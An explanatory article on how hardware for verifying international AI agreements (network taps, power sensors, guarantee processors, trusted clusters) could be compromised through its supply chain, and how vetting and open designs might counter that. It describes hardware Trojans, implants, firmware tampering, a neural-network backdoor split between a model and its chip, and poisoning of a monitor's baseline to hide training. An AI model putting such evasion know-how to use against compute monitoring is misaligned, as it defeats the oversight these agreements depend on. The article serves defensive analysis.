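# Supply-chain tampering and malicious firmware in verification hardware: vetting, open designs and teardowns

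## What verification hardware does and who has to trust it

Verification hardware is equipment that checks whether a party keeps an agreement. Nuclear inspectors have used seals and cameras for this purpose for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed electronic equivalents for agreements on artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, and inspectors can count and watch chips more easily than software or data. But electronic devices contain many parts, many people handle those parts before the device is finished, and an alteration to one may be invisible from outside.

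If two rival states agree to limit AI training, each could declare the training runs in its data centers and let the other check them against samples of the traffic between its AI servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how this could work. A box on the connections between servers copies a random part of the traffic, including the small programs (kernels) that the AI chips run. It can't keep everything, because such a connection carries around 100 gigabytes a second and would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Computers that both states have secured then re-run some of the kernels and compare the box's log with the declared run. According to the paper, making that comparison reliably is an unsolved problem.

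In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the party that checks it. A Prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. A Verifier can be a rival government or a third party such as an international agency. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements put a state in both roles at once, demonstrating its own compliance while checking its rival's.

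The Prover fears espionage and sabotage. The traffic between AI servers can contain the Prover's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and methods. A device with a hidden transmitter could pass these to the Verifier, and one with a hidden switch could stall the data center in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping verification devices off the internet, so that they have no easy way to send data out and the Verifier has no easy way to send one command to many of them at once.

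The Verifier fears that the box will falsely report no violations. The box operates in a building that the Prover controls and where the Prover's technicians work. An altered box could omit undeclared traffic from its sample or log a forgery prepared in advance, and its reports would look just like genuine ones.

Either party could fairly easily address its own fears about the device, but in ways that make it harder for the other to trust. A Verifier that builds the device in its own factories knows what is inside, but the Prover then has to plug in hardware made by a rival. If the Prover builds it, the Verifier has to rely on a rival's hardware instead. Even a sealed case has this problem, because a seal that prevents the Prover from tampering with the device also prevents the Prover from inspecting it.

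### The devices in the proposals

A Verifier could in principle rely on the security features that AI chips already have. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current features are secure enough, and nobody can repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore argue for separate devices, which technicians can add to existing AI chips and whose designers can put security ahead of speed.

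The box in the example is a network tap, and how much it captures depends on where it is placed. Taps on the links between individual chips would capture the most, but those links carry terabytes a second over partly proprietary hardware that would have to be redesigned. Taps between servers or racks are easier to build but capture less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing the tap at the edge of the data center. Its "Secure Gateway Device" computes hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the underlying data, of everything that enters or leaves. Only the hashes go to the Verifier. The Prover stores the originals and must submit any that the Verifier selects to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, a random selection of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least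 one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have run this design as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much, 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that rate, but those devices serve a single owner who trusts them. Even a gateway that worked perfectly would not stop every leak, because a Prover can hide data in an AI model's ordinary answers. In the worst case the paper considers, a Prover with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

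Analog sensors measure physical side effects of computing, such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. In a laboratory test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work and idling. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

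These are good numbers for a small neural network (168 million parameters) on a single chip, but they assume that the Verifier owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it. Even a trustworthy probe may not be enough, because Kimpson found that an operator might blind the monitor without going near the probe. The Verifier sets the alarm threshold from recordings of supposedly permitted work, and adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set cut detection of one run of hidden training to zero. The monitor also raised no alarms on permitted work, so the Verifier had no sign of the failure.

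The "guarantee processor" belongs to a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using a device as the inspector, because it is difficult to find one whom all the major powers would trust with their secrets. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and read what goes in and out. The processor could add up the computation in a training run and sign a statement that the total stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure. If someone broke into the case, a separate mechanism would wipe the signing key. The parties could also configure the processor to block forbidden runs. That option increases the Prover's fear of sabotage, because the agreed design then includes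 an off switch.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets 25 requirements for the system. One rules out backdoors for surveillance or control, which the Prover fears, and the next rules out deliberate flaws that would let insiders bypass the checks, which the Verifier fears. Ideally, the processor would have enough computing power to double-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

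Faster deployment would make this design less secure against supply-chain attacks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the processor into new AI chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker, for instance by replacing the component that connects a server to the network. But because the processor would be added after the AI chip had left its factory, an attacker could separate the two more easily. As of April 2025, a prototype could measure power use, but the full system was still a proposal.

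Trusted clusters are small groups of computers that analyze what the taps and sensors collect and re-run parts of the declared training. Baker and colleagues divide the job of securing a cluster between the Verifier and the Prover. The Verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, while the Prover controls the room around them and ensures that only a small, agreed amount of information leaves it, perhaps no more than a pass or a fail. The Verifier may want to re-run the work on the same type of chip that the Prover used, but the Prover could have put a backdoor in that chip. An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating the chip in software, which avoids the backdoor, costs something like 10,000 times as much.

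In 2025 they listed trusted clusters among the things still to be built. Harack and colleagues reach much the same judgment about a similar arrangement, which combines narrow-purpose devices in data centers with one further data center that both sides have verified. They rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### From design code to installed device

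All of these devices contain chips. A chip goes through roughly ten steps on its way to a data center, and at each step someone has enough access to change it.

| Step | What happens | Who could alter the product |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | Engineers describe the circuit's behavior in a specialized programming language, often buying in ready-made blocks | The designer's staff; the sellers of the blocks |
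| Netlist | Software turns the code into a list of circuit elements and the connections between them | The designer; the maker of the software |
| Layout | Engineers and software turn the list into the exact shapes on every layer of the chip | The designer; layout contractors; the maker of the software |
| Masks | A mask maker writes the shapes onto plates that act as stencils for light | The mask maker; the foundry that orders the plates |
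| Fabrication | The foundry, or chip factory, builds up the layers on a disc of silicon | Foundry staff |
| Packaging | A packaging firm cuts the disc into dies (bare chips) and seals each in a case with electrical contacts | The packaging and testing firms, which could substitute a die |
| Board assembly | An assembler solders the chip to a circuit board beside memory, power and network parts | The assembler; the supplier of any other part |
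| Firmware loading | A factory loads firmware, the low-level code that starts the device and runs its components | The firmware's programmers; the factory; whoever can approve firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses and customs offices handle the device | Any of them, or an intelligence service that intercepts the shipment |
| Installation | Technicians connect the device in the data center | The Prover's staff; visiting inspectors |

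A change to the design code or the masks affects every chip made from them, while a change during shipping affects only the units that somebody intercepts. An agreement with tight margins of error might need a tap or sensor for each AI chip, so an early change could reach millions of devices. More people tend to know about early changes, though. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's mask, because software enforces approvals and the company tests chips for anomalies.

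Checking the early steps from outside is hard. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacks include malicious bought-in blocks and substituted dies, and no software update can remove them once the chip is in service. Firmware is at risk for longer, because the factory burns only some of it permanently into the chip. The rest can change after installation, so someone could still alter the device after the last step in the table.

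### When maker and user are on the same side

Companies usually protect hardware along this chain by trusting at least one party. A bank that rents computers may distrust the firm that runs them and rely on the chip's designer to vouch for the chip. A designer may distrust the foundry and compare finished chips with its own layout. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which neither method works, because a government coordinates the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user, who may all work together against the Verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this was far from their usual assumptions.

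Familiar safeguards offer less protection when the hardware's supplier may be malicious. Secure boot runs only firmware with an approved cryptographic signature, but the company that sells the hardware usually controls the approval. If that company is part of the scheme, it can sign malicious firmware, which will then start normally. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) could identify training with 98% accuracy from performance readings taken inside the chip, but a Verifier who suspects the chip's maker has no reason to trust those readings. Comparing a finished chip with its design also gives little assurance when the designer may have put a backdoor in the design itself.

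A Verifier need not buy taps and sensors from the Prover's suppliers, so the assumption may seem too pessimistic for these devices. Baker and colleagues count the freedom to choose a trusted supplier among the advantages of separate devices, but it helps only the party that chooses. The Prover would then face a designer, a factory and a team of inspectors who might all answer to the Verifier's government, and so would have the same collusion problem. Two things reduce this risk. Collusion on this scale requires many people to keep quiet, which gives whistleblower programs and intelligence agencies a chance to uncover it. States can also agree to measures that an ordinary customer could never demand, such as on-site inspections.

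Proposals for making verification hardware trustworthy rely on three things: a supply chain that vetted companies control from end to end, an open design that both sides have examined or drawn up together, or a device so simple and closely confined that it could do little harm even if somebody had altered it. Most combine all three but differ on which to rely on most. That choice depends on five questions of fact: whether taking a chip apart can show that it matches its design, how much inspectors can infer about unopened devices from the ones they open, whether anyone can detect malicious firmware, whether a device that passes inspection stays trustworthy in use, and whether rival states would disclose enough to trust each other's devices.

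## How devices are compromised before and after delivery

No confirmed case of tampering involves AI verification hardware, most of which exists only as prototypes and proposals. The evidence comes from other equipment that attackers had a strong reason to alter, such as cipher machines, routers, servers and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. A manufacturer, a government or authentic internal documents have confirmed some of these cases. Others remain allegations, and researchers have shown many of the subtlest attacks only in laboratories.

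| Compromise | What changes | Access it needs | Whom it would serve | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious design | The circuit description, or the output of the design software | A designer, a seller of ready-made blocks or a toolmaker | The party whose suppliers design the chip | Unexplained logic in the design files; the chip itself matches its design |
| Foundry change | The layout or the chemical treatment of the silicon | Foundry or mask-making staff | The party with influence over the foundry | A difference between chip and layout, sometimes with no change to the wiring |
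| Substituted part | A chip, battery or other component | The assembler or a parts supplier | Either | A part with the wrong contents, perhaps in the right package |
| Implant | An extra component inside the device | Anyone who can open the case | The Verifier if it spies, the Prover if it falsifies readings | The component itself, new solder, extra weight, radio signals |
| Interdiction | The delivery route, then the device | Carriers, customs officers or an intelligence service | A government on the route, often the Prover's | Delays, disturbed packaging, and whatever the interceptor added |
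| Altered firmware | Stored code | The factory, the update system or a few hours with the device | Either | Code that differs from the approved version |
| Stolen signing key | Nothing at first; the thief can then approve any firmware | The place where the maker keeps its keys | Whoever holds the key | No sign in the signature, which is valid |
| Change during repair | Any part or code in one unit | A technician with a reason to open it | Usually the Prover, who houses the device | A broken seal, or a part missing from the records |

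A Verifier that supplies the device has its best chance to tamper with it during design and manufacture. Once the device crosses the Prover's border, the Prover's customs officers, guards and technicians are the people around it. The number of devices an attacker has to reach depends on the aim. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that getting around rules on AI development would require compromising many chips, while smuggling out one powerful model might require compromising only one device.

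### Trojans built into a chip

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a condition, such as a particular number on a particular set of wires, and activates the payload. The payload then does the damage, for example by leaking a key, switching off a check or replacing one output with another. Until the condition occurs, the chip works as specified.

Functional testing, in which engineers feed a chip inputs and check its outputs, rarely sets off a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit number, a tester that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trigger can also count clock ticks. At a billion ticks a second, a 50-bit counter takes 13 days to fill, by which time the factory has long finished with the chip.

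A network tap is especially vulnerable to Trojans that activate when they receive a specific number, because it reads the Prover's data. A Prover with such a Trojan in the tap can activate it at any time by sending the number. A Verifier with a Trojan in the same tap but no connection to the device would probably have to use a timer.

The simplest place to add a Trojan is the design code, or the software that translates the code into a circuit. Every later stage then copies the Trojan, so comparing the finished chip with its layout doesn't reveal it. Reviewers can search the design files for circuits that almost never affect the output, as any trigger must be. This catches many published examples, but Zhang, Yuan and Xu showed in *DeTrust* (2014) that an attacker who knows the search method can spread a trigger over several steps so that no part of it looks unusual.

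A Trojan can also work with software that looks harmless. Researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida divided a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it, an attack they call HAMLOCK. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, they altered at most three of the model's neurons so that a chosen pattern in an image produced unusually high values. One small circuit on the chip detected those values, and a second forced the attacker's chosen answer. The simplest version worked on every image that contained the pattern. Without the malicious chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of those images, and two standard backdoor-detection tools found nothing.

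The circuits added at most about a tenth of a percent to the chip's area, as estimated with commercial design tools. HAMLOCK has so far been shown only in the laboratory and only on image classifiers, but it is relevant to the trusted clusters that would re-run a Prover's work. If a cluster used AI chips from the Prover's suppliers, checking the models and the chips separately could miss a backdoor that needs both.

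The best-documented compromise of a design, in cipher machines sold by the Swiss company Crypto AG, needed no trigger. The company sold machines to more than 120 governments during and after the Cold War. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. From then on it sold secure machines to friendly governments and machines with weakened encryption to the rest. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the ownership later that year.

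Testing a Crypto AG machine would not reveal its weakness to customers, because it did encrypt their messages, but not well enough to keep out the company's owners. The operation came closest to failing when the company's own engineers became suspicious. According to the *Post*, one of them designed an algorithm so strong that managers stopped production after the factory had built 50 machines with it. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company had Western ties and never became customers. Many others chose it partly because it was based in neutral Switzerland.

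A foundry would add a Trojan to the finished layout, so reviewing the design code would not reveal it. Yang, Hicks and colleagues built such a chip for *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016). Their trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge, attached to a wire that rarely switches many times in quick succession. Each switch adds a little charge, which leaks away if the wire stops switching. When a program makes the wire switch rapidly, the capacitor fills and flips the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor.

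The team had an open-source processor manufactured with this change, and a program without special privileges could take control of it. None of their ordinary test programs activated the trigger. Tools that search a chip's digital description for suspicious logic are unlikely to detect the attack, because it can take up as little space as one logic gate and the charge in the capacitor doesn't appear in that description. An inspector would have to find one extra element among the many thousands on the chip.

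*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to tamper with a chip without adding any circuitry. Chip makers add impurities, called dopants, to tiny regions of silicon to control how each region conducts. By changing the dopants in existing transistors, an attacker can permanently fix their outputs at one or zero. The wires and the number of transistors stay the same, so an ordinary optical image of the chip looks right, although later researchers made such changes visible with electron microscopes.

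Becker and colleagues applied the idea to the published design of Intel's random number generator. Security keys depend on such numbers being impossible to guess. The researchers fixed most of the generator's internal values, so that its 128-bit outputs were only as unpredictable as a random 32-bit number. Someone who knew the fixed values would have about four billion possibilities to try, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. To everyone else the output still looked random, and it passed the standard statistical tests. The researchers also chose the fixed values so that the chip would pass its built-in self-test.

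This Trojan's payload is always on, and testing misses it because the damage looks like normal operation. In verification hardware, it could let either side guess the device's signing key and so forge its reports. But Becker and colleagues did not manufacture the chip, and there is no public case of a foundry doing what either team described. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because these attacks are designed to go unnoticed and few people take chips apart to look for them.

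### Parts, implants and intercepted shipments

After the foundry has finished, an attacker no longer needs to understand chip design, because swapping a part can be enough. *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand, 2026) describes a case involving hardware wallets, which generate and store the secret keys to a person's cryptocurrency. Attackers took genuine wallets made by the Czech company Trezor, replaced the main processor with an unlocked one of the same type, and sold them on a Russian marketplace. A genuine wallet creates a random recovery phrase, a list of words from which any compatible device can rebuild the keys, but the altered wallets picked a phrase from a fixed list that the attackers had prepared.

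In the worst confirmed case, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at almost the same time in September 2024. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged the operation. Reuters reported that the battery packs contained a thin sheet of explosive and no metal detonator. Its sources said Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners after delivery without triggering an alarm. The pagers worked normally for months and then failed together on command, which closely matches the sabotage the Prover fears.

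An implant is a component added to a device without replacing the original parts. It can read or change the signals between two other components, and neither requires expensive equipment. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a two-dollar chip inside a Cisco firewall, using parts and tools that cost under $200 in total. When the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator's keyboard and gave him remote access.

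It is still disputed whether a government has done something similar to servers on a large scale. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had used subcontractors in China to add chips about the size of a grain of rice to server motherboards during assembly. The motherboards were made for Supermicro, an American company. The magazine relied on 17 unnamed sources and said that almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received the altered boards.

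Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and repeated the central claim in 2021, but the claim remains an allegation. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, which counts heavily against the story as told because so many of the boards were supposedly in circulation.

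The US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, described its own interceptions in writing. According to an internal document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 from Edward Snowden's files, agency staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants, repacked it and sent it on. Photographs show them opening a box marked with Cisco's logo. In one operation the buyer was Syria's state telecommunications company, and several months passed before the implant made contact.

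The agency declined to discuss specific operations, but its own document confirms that it practiced interdiction. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later began shipping some equipment to addresses unconnected to the customer, so that an interceptor could not tell whose it was. A Verifier could not do the same, because its devices have to go to the Prover's data centers, and the Prover's customs service can open the crates.

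### The Ledger and Trezor implants

The most detailed public evidence on implants dates from October 2026, when thieves emptied hundreds of hardware wallets made by the French company Ledger. A security chip in a Ledger wallet creates a 24-word recovery phrase and shows it on a small screen for the owner to copy onto paper. Anyone who learns the phrase can take the money without touching the wallet. The design therefore keeps the phrase away from computers and networks, but the wallet still has to show it on the screen.

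Ledger knew that people might add hardware to its wallets years before criminals did so. At the end of 2018, researchers demonstrated an implant that pressed a Ledger wallet's confirmation button by radio. Ledger replied that the attack was impractical and that a motivated hacker would use a more efficient method, such as spying on the owner's PIN with a camera. In 2021, criminals mailed altered wallets to customers whose addresses had leaked in a data breach. Grand notes that these wallets had a USB drive soldered inside, with malware to steal the owner's recovery phrase.

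A more capable implant surfaced in August 2025, when a Reddit user described finding an unfamiliar circuit board inside a second-hand Ledger Nano X. Grand, a hardware engineer, took the device apart. The attackers had fitted a smaller battery to make room for the board and altered the charge gauge to always show full. A tiny processor monitored the wires between the security chip and the screen. It compared the display data with stored shapes of the letters a to z, identified the words of the recovery phrase and sent them out through a 4G modem. The attackers had not locked the processor, so Grand could read its program.

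According to Onchain Diary's *The Ledger Supply-Chain Hack*, Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed Mt. Gox exchange, said that Ledger had received reports of tampering from at least two customers, the first in or after December 2025, but had issued no public warning that he knew of. Karpelès bought a tampered wallet in Malaysia, opened it and warned the public on October 8, 2026. Under the screen, where there should have been padding, he found a board with a processor, an antenna, a mobile modem and an embedded SIM card.

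Karpelès said the wallet with the implant arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's Genuine Check, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026). That check is a kind of attestation, in which the security chip proves cryptographically that it is authentic, as the one in the tampered wallet was. Ledger's documentation already warned that the check cannot detect some physical changes, including spy implants, when the original chip is intact (FrenchWeb, *LEDGER : un implant matériel met à l'épreuve la sécurité*).

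The thefts became public on October 9. Ledger told CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Southeast Asia, to stop selling its products, and the next day it confirmed an implant in one customer's wallet. On October 13 its security team, the Donjon, said in a statement reported by The Block that the implant captured the recovery phrase during setup and sent it over the mobile network. The implant did not modify the security chip or the operating system, or change any transaction. Ledger said it had no sign of a breach in its own systems, and that every confirmed theft in the October 9 incident involved a device from CryptoBilis. Its chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, called physical tampering "a risk for the whole industry". Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack* reports that Ledger began a review of its resellers and its tamper protection.

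It is still unclear where the implants were installed. Ledger's products come from factories in France, Hungary and Vietnam and pass through a warehouse in France or a distribution center in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Crypto hard wallet maker Ledger suspends sales in S-E Asia*. Most of the tampered wallets seem to have been new, which makes it less likely that somebody bought, altered and returned them. Karpelès thought that the latest boards came from a manufacturer, while the earlier ones looked handmade. If so, somebody may have been altering wallets in bulk, as Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* suggests.

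Wallets with implants may also have reached buyers through sellers other than CryptoBilis. A customer in Germany reported an implant in a wallet from MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain, which then stopped selling Ledger products. In a second set of German reports, an X user known as Johannes said he had found implants in two wallets from different MediaMarkt stores. The Block noted that nobody had independently verified his claims.

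All the large figures for the losses come from third parties. An anonymous analyst known as Specter first put the losses above $86 million. FrenchWeb reports that on October 11 Bitquery, a blockchain analysis company, estimated them at $93.2 million across 315 wallets. By October 16 Bitquery's estimate had risen to $102 million across 335 wallets, according to Onchain Diary. These estimates depend on which transactions the analysts attribute to the attack, and Ledger has verified neither the total nor the number of victims.

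Singapore police have confirmed a much smaller amount, about S$3.5 million (roughly US$2.7 million) lost in two cases. Their October 28 statement, reported in The Straits Times' *About $3.5 million lost in S'pore*, also said that Ledger devices from certain shops contained malicious components. The implants and some of the thefts are therefore well established, but the total amount stolen remains uncertain.

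Trezor had also sold wallets through CryptoBilis. On October 13 it announced that there was "not a single piece of evidence" that anyone had compromised its devices. The journalist Kim Zetter reported the same day, in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (2026), that Grand disagreed, saying he had found implants in two Trezor wallets and had told the company in August. Two weeks later, a customer in Indonesia opened his Trezor Safe 5 and found an extra board behind the screen, with a mobile modem and an antenna. Trezor warned its customers before it had received the device, as Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026) reports.

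By mid-November Trezor had confirmed implants in three Safe 5 wallets from CryptoBilis, one by examining it in the laboratory and two from their owners' photographs (Clubic, *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor*). The implants encrypted what they captured and stored it if they could not reach a network. They did not alter the wallet's firmware or security chip. On November 11 Trezor released new firmware that, by its account, stops the known implants from reading the phrase, though it cannot protect phrases they have already sent. Trezor had received no reports of stolen funds when it issued its first warning. Protos reported that four other Trezor wallets from CryptoBilis had shown no evidence of tampering.

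The Indonesian customer had noticed that his wallet's weight was wrong. Trezor nevertheless advised owners against weighing or opening theirs, because small differences in weight can have other causes and users cannot reliably inspect a device themselves. Inspectors with a reference device and a laboratory would be better able to detect these implants, which were ordinary circuit boards visible to anyone who opened the case.

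A Verifier could use an implant like this in a network tap to spy on the Prover. Baker and colleagues proposed keeping verification devices off the internet, but an implant with its own modem could still send data out. The Prover could block its signal by shielding the room. A dishonest Prover would need an implant that can change data as well as read it. If this implant were placed between a sensor and the chip that signs the sensor's readings, it could send the chip false measurements, which the chip would sign with a valid signature. The wallet implants did not alter data, but they were attached to the wires where such an attack would start.

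### Firmware, signing keys and repairs

An attacker can alter a device's firmware without changing any physical part. Rashid (2018) demonstrated this on the Ledger Nano S, a cryptocurrency wallet that paired a security chip with an ordinary processor. The security chip checked the processor's firmware using a copy that the processor itself supplied. Rashid's altered firmware supplied the genuine code while running its own. Ledger's later Nano X had a similar weakness. The security laboratory at Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed the firmware on the Nano X's ordinary processor so that the wallet acted as a keyboard and could take control of the owner's computer.

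In 2025 Ledger's Donjon did similar work on a competitor's wallet, the Trezor Safe 3. It removed the main processor and disturbed the chip's power supply to read out its memory, after which an attacker could load malicious software. The Block's *Trezor discloses potential vulnerability in older Safe 3 crypto wallets* reports that this requires physical access and considerable skill. All three results come from laboratories, but they matter for verification hardware because an attacker needs the device only once, before its owner sets it up, and an intelligence service that intercepts a shipment has the time and skill to do this.

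In one confirmed case, malicious code reached customers through the manufacturer's own updates. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code in its firewall software. One change added a hidden password. Another, made about three years earlier, replaced a number in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, letting whoever chose the new number decrypt customers' private connections.

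Juniper's code used a random number generator that Aarne and Petrie cite as a standard the NSA may have weakened on purpose, though this remains an allegation. Whoever broke into the code could exploit the suspected weakness by changing a single value. Customers installed the altered code as a normal update. Anyone who compared it with the previous version and understood what the new value did could have detected the tampering.

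An attacker who steals the signing key can sign firmware that secure boot will accept, without breaking into the manufacturer's code. In 2023 extortionists published files from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products in the files, as well as keys covering 116 products for a start-up check that Intel builds into its processors. Manufacturers fix the values for that check permanently in the hardware, so computers already in use cannot switch to a new key.

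A Prover that stole a verification device's signing key, or got it from a cooperating manufacturer, could load firmware that ignores forbidden training. This firmware would pass a signature check, but an inspector could detect the change by comparing the code with the version both sides had agreed on, provided the copy read from the device matched what it was running.

A device that was clean on arrival can still be compromised in any of these ways during a repair. For *Shattered Trust* (2017), Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University built malicious replacement touchscreens for two Android devices, using parts that cost less than $10. The devices accepted whatever the screen sent without checking it. A malicious screen could record what the owner typed, install software and, combined with a flaw in the operating system, take over the device. This too is a laboratory result,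 but repair shops routinely get the access it requires.

In a data center, the repair technician would normally work for the Prover, and the Prover could easily cause a fault that calls for a repair. If the Verifier instead forbade repairs and replaced every broken unit with a new one, each replacement would travel the same route and be handled by the same people as the original. The broken unit would also be hard to dispose of, because it may still contain signing keys that the Prover wants or traffic records that the Prover would not let the Verifier take away.

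## The case for controlled supply chains and vetted suppliers

Each of the compromises described so far needed someone with access to the device or its design. A controlled supply chain limits that access to people the buyer has checked, and it records what they do. Defense ministries buy much of their most sensitive equipment this way. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, makes some of their chips in its own factory.

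Supporters of controlled supply chains point out that a test looks for particular kinds of tampering, so an attacker who knows the test can choose another kind, such as the weakened random number generator in the last section. Vetting people doesn't require the buyer to guess what an attacker would change. The attacker has to recruit or plant an insider at the right step, and if two people must approve every change, one insider may not be enough.

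Controlled supply chains and vetted suppliers don't help anyone who distrusts the party in control. Crypto AG's owners were able to weaken its products because they had firm control over them.

### Who supplies the hardware and who holds it

How much vetting helps a Verifier depends on where the hardware comes from and where it ends up. According to Baker and colleagues, a Verifier most needs elaborate hardware checks when a device comes from suppliers it distrusts and is operated by the Prover. The security features in the Prover's own AI chips would probably meet both conditions, but separate devices need not meet either.

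| Whose suppliers | Who holds it | Example | What the Verifier has to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's | Verifier | Computers in a trusted cluster | Disloyal staff and careless suppliers |
| Verifier's | Prover | A network tap in the Prover's data center | Tampering in transit or after delivery |
| Prover's | Verifier | The Prover's type of AI chip, used in a trusted cluster | A backdoor in the chip, which the Prover might activate through the data it submits |
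| Prover's | Prover | Security features in the Prover's AI chips | Tampering at any stage |

A Verifier can rely on vetting most in the situation described in the first row. It can buy from companies it trusts, and because it also runs the machines, it has extra ways to stop anyone from triggering a Trojan. Baker and colleagues add that the Verifier could run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results.

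The Prover would rank the rows differently, because a rival supplies the hardware in the first two. Since a tap sits on the Prover's own network, the Prover has more reason to care who made it than who made the computers in a trusted cluster.

### Checks from the factory to the data center

A buyer usually starts by vetting the supplier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how in Special Publication 800-161, its guidance on supply-chain risk, revised in 2022 and updated in 2024. The buyer should find out who owns the supplier, whether a foreign government can influence it, and which other companies it depends on. The supplier should record where each component came from and who has handled it, and agree to tell the buyer about any compromise. The guidance also covers inspecting delivered parts at random or when something looks wrong, training people to spot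 counterfeits, and disposing of old components. Contracts should pass these requirements down to the supplier's own suppliers.

NIST leaves each buyer to decide how much risk to accept. That suits a Verifier choosing a company to build its taps, but a Prover has little reason to believe its rival's assessment.

Even a diligent buyer can be wrong about who owns a supplier. When the CIA and West German intelligence bought Crypto AG, a law firm in Liechtenstein hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that named no owner, according to the *Washington Post*. Checks on employees' finances, foreign contacts and past conduct work best when a government is investigating its own citizens, and neither side could easily vet the other side's citizens.

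The US Department of Defense accredits whole companies to supply chips. Its Trusted Foundry program began in 2004 with a contract for access to IBM's American factories. The department later accredited dozens of other firms, which together cover design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. Accredited firms must protect sensitive designs and document who has custody of the product at each step. Baker and colleagues mention the program as a possible source of hardware for a Verifier that wants a designer and foundry it can trust.

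The program has had trouble keeping up with commercial technology. The department buys around 1% of the world's chips, which is too little to sustain a leading factory. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, to take over its chip factories. Three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips. It still supplies the department under a ten-year contract from 2023 worth up to $3.1 billion. In 2024 the US government also awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make more advanced chips for defense.

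Since about 2020 the department has also been looking for ways to use ordinary commercial factories. Under an approach it calls quantifiable assurance, data from a chip's production and testing would be the evidence that nobody had altered it. This counts somewhat against relying on vetted suppliers alone, since the best-known buyer of trusted chips wants to depend less on accreditation. For verification, an older factory could probably make the chips for a power sensor, but a trusted cluster that re-runs AI training needs something close to the latest AI chips.

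Once the supplier has chosen the parts, it can list them in a bill of materials. A hardware list gives the maker and part number of each chip, board and connector, and a software list gives the version of each program and library. If researchers find a flaw in one component, the owner can look up which devices contain it. An inspector who opens a device can also use the list to find parts that should not be there.

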